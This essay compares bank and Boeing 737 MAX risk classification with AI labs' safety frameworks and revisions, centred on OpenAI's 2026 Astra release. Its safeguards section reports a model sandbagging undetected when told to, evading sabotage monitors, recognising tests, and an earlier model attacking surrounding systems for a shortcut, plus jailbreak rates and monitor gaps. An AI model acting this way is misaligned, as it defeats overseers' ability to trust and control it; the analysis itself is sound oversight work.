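All three studies use data from 2013 or earlier, so they can't show whether the reforms removed the bias. Back-testing can still raise the amount of capital a bank must hold. In 2025 the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more after a volatile quarter, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*.

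### Four grades of failure

Aircraft makers decide how severe a failure would be before they know how often it will happen. American certification practice uses four classes.

| Class | What the failure could do | How often it may happen, per flight hour | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduce safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | No calculation of probability required |
| Major | Reduce control or backup systems, or add to the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 | No detailed failure analysis required |
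| Hazardous | Greatly reduce safety margins, or kill or seriously injure a few people | 1 in 10 million | Detailed failure analysis |
| Catastrophic | Destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single fault | Detailed failure analysis |

A higher class usually requires duplicate sensors or computers, because a single part can rarely meet the stricter limits. The manufacturer proposes the class, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must accept the safety assessment. But the FAA can delegate much of this review to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf.

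### Why Boeing called an MCAS failure "major"

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

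According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates accidents, Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". This classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the tail movement, counteract it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would make MCAS move it. The pilots in the simulator therefore didn't face the vibrating control column and the speed and altitude warnings that the accident crews had to handle at the same time.

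Boeing also failed to consider that MCAS could activate repeatedly (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). On the first of the two flights, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. According to a passage of the Indonesian report quoted by AirInsight, the "major" classification meant Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses, one tracing what each fault could cause and the other tracing a dangerous event back to its possible causes. Either might have drawn attention to the danger of relying on one sensor, which the FAA (2022) later listed as the first safety issue to fix.

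In March 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and left the hazard class unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the software evolved.

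Boeing did classify one MCAS failure as "hazardous", apparently for conditions outside normal flight. The limit for a hazardous failure was once in 10 million hours, but Boeing multiplied the failure rate by the chance of the aircraft being in those conditions, which it put at 1 in 1,000. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. JATR thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

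### An honest mistake or a convenient one

Much of this looks like honest error. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were the same for all its models and consistent with FAA guidance. That guidance allowed pilots one second to recognise a problem and three more to react, but JATR could find no studies to support it. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the US transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so a check of compliance alone would have passed the aircraft.

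Other evidence suggests that Boeing's interests played a part. JATR heard of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which affected how much training airlines had to give. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, even after the crashes Boeing improperly influenced FAA tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

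Boeing's engineers probably chose the "major" class by reusing a familiar assumption that suited the company, and none of this proves that the motive was to save money. Few people were in a position to question the assumption. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing, and DOT OIG found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### The 2020 reform

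Congress kept delegation but restricted it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, regardless of how they classified those systems.

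The Act also bars the FAA from delegating the review of a critical design feature until the agency has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour. A feature is critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The rule would probably have covered MCAS, because one of its failures was rated "hazardous", but somebody still has to judge the severity before the rule applies. Anthropic's external review requirement has the same weakness.

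The employees who act for the FAA still work for the manufacturer. A panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions on pay and furloughs. DOT OIG had earlier found it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing.

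### What carries over to AI

The bias in banks' estimates was smaller where outsiders had something to compare them with, and this is the banking result that applies most directly to AI. Behn and colleagues found weaker effects for the few companies with external credit ratings, and Plosser and Santos found the same for publicly traded companies. A government institute that ran the same capability tests as the developer could provide such a comparison without having to decide the tier.

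Back-testing could also be adapted to AI. A developer could publish the highest score it thinks anyone will get from a model within six months, and outsiders could count how often somebody beats it. METR's score on AI research tasks, more than double what Anthropic got from the same version of Claude Sonnet, might have counted as one such miss. A single miss proves little, but a developer whose predictions were repeatedly beaten on the tests that trigger duties, and not on others, would need to explain why.

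AI companies could learn from aviation to test their assumptions about people. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, much as a developer may assume that novices can't turn a model's advice into a weapon. The trial that gave novices real laboratory work tested such an assumption under fairly realistic conditions, unlike Boeing's simulator sessions.

Neither industry shows how often AI companies put a model in too low a tier. Banks make enough loans for a bias in their forecasts to show up quickly. If a bank forecasts that 1.8 percent of its 50,000 loans will default and 2.5 percent do, it has 1,250 defaults instead of 900. If defaults were independent, chance would normally move the total by only about 30. An AI company might put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year when it is really 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent if the company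 were right and 90 percent if it were wrong, so a clean record would reveal almost nothing about which figure was correct.

Aviation also deals with rare disasters, but it has decades of flight records and largely settled definitions of failure. AI companies' thresholds are a few years old and change often. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI developers should set limits on risk directly, as aviation does. It finds this more principled in theory but recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

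The comparison with banks may also be unfair to AI companies. A bank can slightly bias thousands of estimates without anyone noticing, whereas an AI company makes a few determinations a year and publishes reasons for many of them. But the German banks reported too little risk even though a supervisor had to approve every model, and most AI companies' determinations need no outside approval.

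## Whether the duties hold once a tier is reached or disputed

Placing a model in the right tier may not protect people if the company then weakens or neglects the tier's requirements. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026 was the first public test of the duties at the top of its cybersecurity scale. Anthropic has a longer record because it has rewritten its thresholds and commitments several times since 2023.

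### Five ways a duty can fail

| How the duty fails | Possible example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The company never declares the tier | OpenAI published no tier for the prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Test results or logs as strong as those of a model the company did place in the tier |
| The company redefines the threshold | Anthropic's 2026 changes to its threshold for automated research | Results that meet the old wording but not the new one |
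| The company narrows the duty | Anthropic's 2025 change to its security standard | A shorter list of required protections, adopted just before a model needed them |
| The company replaces the framework | Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 | Old commitments with no counterpart in the new document |
| The company declares the duty met on weak evidence | OpenAI's finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient | No test result that would have counted as a failure, or a failure that the company ignored |

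Outsiders can detect a changed threshold, a narrower duty or a new framework by comparing published versions. They will find it harder to tell when a company has reached a tier without declaring it, or has weak grounds for claiming compliance, because most of the evidence is in the company's own records. A change in the text doesn't prove that a duty failed, since the old duty may have been pointless or the new one may protect people better.

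### Astra from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical tier until it has specified a Critical standard for its safeguards. Development can then continue only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Models that are only "forecasted to reach" Critical also need additional safeguards, so some of OpenAI's duties apply before it makes a final determination.

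| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused some work on Astra | Additional safeguards during development if it forecast that Astra would reach Critical |
| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, was still holding its largest run, and would change the framework | The same |
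| August 28 | Restarted the large run | The same |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and sufficient safeguards during development |
| September 3 | Released Astra | Sufficient safeguards for the release |

The August 7 pause covered only Astra work that did not meet OpenAI's new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

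It is less clear that the tier caused the two-week training pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. But in its September 1 statement, OpenAI said it paused after the Hugging Face break-in to harden its training infrastructure. If the break-in would have led to the same pause without the tier, the pause isn't good evidence that the duty worked.

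OpenAI's expansion of monitoring was more clearly a result of the tier. After the break-in, the company began requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. When it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's case for the tier relied partly on benchmarks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws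 during that test.

The expert-led tests came closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this build lacked some of the public version's security measures. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

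The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, the security firm that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the High tier. It chose Critical instead, so it would be unfair to accuse it of hiding Astra's tier.

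### What the halt required

Read literally, the framework implies that OpenAI should stop developing Astra, write a Critical standard, and then resume. In April 2025 the company had no such standard. The framework's appendix of example safeguards covers only the High tier, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It reached Critical without publishing an update. OpenAI had not promised one, but the framework was supposed to define the missing standard.

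OpenAI could reasonably argue that the stricter requirements it set in August for isolating Astra, protecting its weights and monitoring its actions count as the specified standard, even though they appeared in blog posts. It also kept each workload on hold until that workload met them, which is stricter than the halt clause requires, since the clause ends the halt once a standard exists.

The restart on August 28 is harder to reconcile with the text. OpenAI resumed the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. It said its new safety and security requirements were in place by then. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the halt had ended properly. But they may have been general improvements after the break-in, in which case OpenAI resumed work on a more capable successor without having specified the standard. Its announcements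 don't settle this, because none of them identifies any requirements as the Critical standard.

The September 1 statement comes closest to a standard that outsiders could apply. It says that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Outsiders would also need a measure for each goal, such as how many hours the safeguards must withstand an expert attacker, or how quickly a monitor must stop an unauthorised action.

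### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI's case for release covered two dangers, people misusing Astra and Astra acting without permission.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to misuse with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Without the separate filters that also protect the released product, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the filters on, previously reported jailbreaks produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench. Four outside firms looked for new jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

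To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut that involved attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in these simulations. A new monitor reads the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

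Almost all the evidence needed to argue against these safeguards is in OpenAI's own system card. OpenAI relied more on monitoring for Astra, even though the model was harder to monitor. Astra can control its written reasoning more easily than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. It also showed signs of recognising a test in 8.8 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its good behaviour in tests may be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

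The monitor also runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each action first, so Astra could do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

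The 91.5 percent figure looks less reassuring for a persistent attacker. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent.

This result shows how much of the case depends on the filters, account bans and identity checks. It doesn't estimate the danger from the released product, because OpenAI wrote the prompts to be unusually difficult and the filters are supposed to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

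There is good evidence that Astra was safer in these respects than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is weaker, because OpenAI has not published what result would have made them insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership saw a fuller internal report, which might specify this. Until an outsider with access to that report confirms that OpenAI applied its own standard strictly, the public has to trust the company that it did.

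### A framework that OpenAI planned to rewrite

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a more definite rule. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. To release a model like Astra under that rule, OpenAI would have had to lower its score by two levels.

The 2025 version dropped the rule. OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards on, and preferred to examine each safeguard separately. The technical reasoning is sound, because a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if an attacker could easily break the refusals. But outsiders could compare the old limit with a test score, and OpenAI replaced it with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. The revision probably improved the testing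 but made the duty harder to enforce.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, and it's unclear whether that will be part of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework.

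The delay leaves the old halt clause in force on paper, but the clause may not be legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document from May, describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI could argue that California's SB 53 binds it only to the compliance document, which would make the halt a voluntary promise. The state could reply that the same passage describes the two documents as together setting out OpenAI's practices.

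### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because the company publishes its old policies and a list of what it changed.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Was the old rule about to bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The autonomy threshold became a checkpoint that prompts further study | These abilities did not warrant stronger safeguards | Probably not, since Anthropic judged its models well short of the thresholds |
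| May 14, 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard stopped covering some insiders | Theft by these insiders added little to the dangers that ASL-3 addressed | Yes, eight days later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped fixed levels for future models and the unilateral commitment to pause | Fixed controls were too rigid, and pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead | Quite possibly, since Claude Opus 4.6 was close to some thresholds |
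| April and July 2026 | Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated research | In April, to clarify the meaning without significantly changing it | Possibly, since METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled |

Before the insider change on May 14, the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by employees with access to systems that process those weights. Anthropic activated the standard on May 22, when it released Claude Opus 4.

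Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had lowered the bar at the last minute to meet it. He didn't know how many employees had this kind of access, but thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that ignores insiders may also protect less well against outsiders. Anthropic's reason was somewhat persuasive in the case of novices seeking weapons advice, who would find it much easier to misuse the public product than to recruit an employee. However, Anthropic could have made that argument months earlier, when nobody would have suspected that it needed the exemption.

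Anthropic's changes to the wording of its thresholds don't always free it from a duty, as the July 2026 text of the automated research threshold shows. The April clarification had made the threshold harder to reach, but the July wording counts an expected doubling as well as one that has already happened. That allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met in November.

### The commitment to pause

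In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. Its February 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the stricter measures are now among the industry recommendations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop alone if competitors kept going. Anthropic made the same argument in the policy, adding that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

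Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the work on the new policy and defended it in a personal post. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He argued that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. He also thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and he expected more from regular risk reports and outside review.

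This is a good defence against the charge of bad faith. Karnofsky had written in 2024 that voluntary promises would not be enough, and a year of internal argument does not look like a sudden reaction to one model's test results. It works less well as a defence of the original promise, because competitors were always likely to continue. A commitment that lapses when they do would rarely have required a pause, and most people who relied on it in 2023 didn't know that.

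Compliance is harder to check without escalating tiers, whose loss Williams and Freund noted in their analysis for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. An outsider could in principle establish whether Anthropic had put a listed measure in place. Judging whether an argument that the risk is low is good enough is much harder, and two competent reviewers may disagree. However, part of what Anthropic gave up was a list of higher protections that it had never written.

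Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with AI capabilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Losing that moment is a serious drawback, because a threshold is useful partly for forcing a company to decide on a particular day. Anthropic's deadlines for risk reports replace some of this pressure, but the company can publish a report on time and still conclude that nothing needs to change.

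No capability tier required the release pause that Amodei announced in November, so the pause shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to accept a delay and that they could choose when to pause and for how long.

### Duties that did bind

The clearest case of a company doing what its policy required is Anthropic's use of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. These included filters for dangerous weapons questions and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. The protections cost money and annoyed legitimate users, but Anthropic kept them for later models. The insider exemption narrowed the duty but left most of it in place.

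The August restrictions also delayed OpenAI's frontier research, according to the company. Eleven days after it announced that Astra might be Critical, a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The break-in caused some of the disruption, but the published tier probably made it harder to resume quickly, since OpenAI had told the public and the White House that it was slowing down.

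Both companies had largely prepared for the duties they carried out, Anthropic before it launched Opus 4 and OpenAI by tightening its security after the break-in. They did worse on duties they had not prepared for, such as Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 protections and OpenAI's unpublished Critical standard. A company that reaches a tier before defining its duties has to define them while the release of a finished product depends on the outcome.

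### Learning or evasion

Companies should revise these policies. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would become too easy or which safeguards would work, and a company that kept every early rule would waste effort on the wrong dangers. But the same revision can both reflect what a company has learned and conveniently free it from a duty.

Timing is the most useful clue to whether Anthropic changed a rule to escape it. Anthropic changed its autonomy threshold when no model was close to triggering stronger safeguards, so it had little to avoid. It changed the insider rule eight days before the rule would have applied. That is the most suspicious case, even if the reason was sound. The February 2026 policy is an intermediate case, because Anthropic's reason for the change predated Opus 4.6, but it acted just as its old rule-out standard was becoming difficult to meet.

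What replaced the old rule also helps show whether a company was learning or avoiding its duties. The February policy added risk reports, and METR used the August report to challenge Anthropic's claims in public. This is some evidence of learning, because a company trying only to avoid its duties would be unlikely to give critics more material. The insider change added nothing comparable. Outsiders can't judge OpenAI's rewrite this way until the company publishes it.

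The difference would be easier to see if companies had to disclose, for a year after any change, what the old text would have required for each new model. Anthropic would have had to say in May 2025 whether its security met the original insider standard, and after February 2026 whether the old policy required a pause. Few people would care about a change that gave the same result for every model, but if the results differed, the company would have to defend the lighter duty for a specific model.

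A waiting period would go further. If any change that loosens a duty took effect only after 90 days, the insider exemption of May 14, 2025 would have started on August 12, and Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4, delay the model, or openly declare an exception. The rule would delay some useful corrections, and a company could still avoid it by planning changes far enough ahead, but it would at least stop a company from loosening a duty in the week before that duty applies. Changes that tighten a duty, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra, could still take effect immediately.
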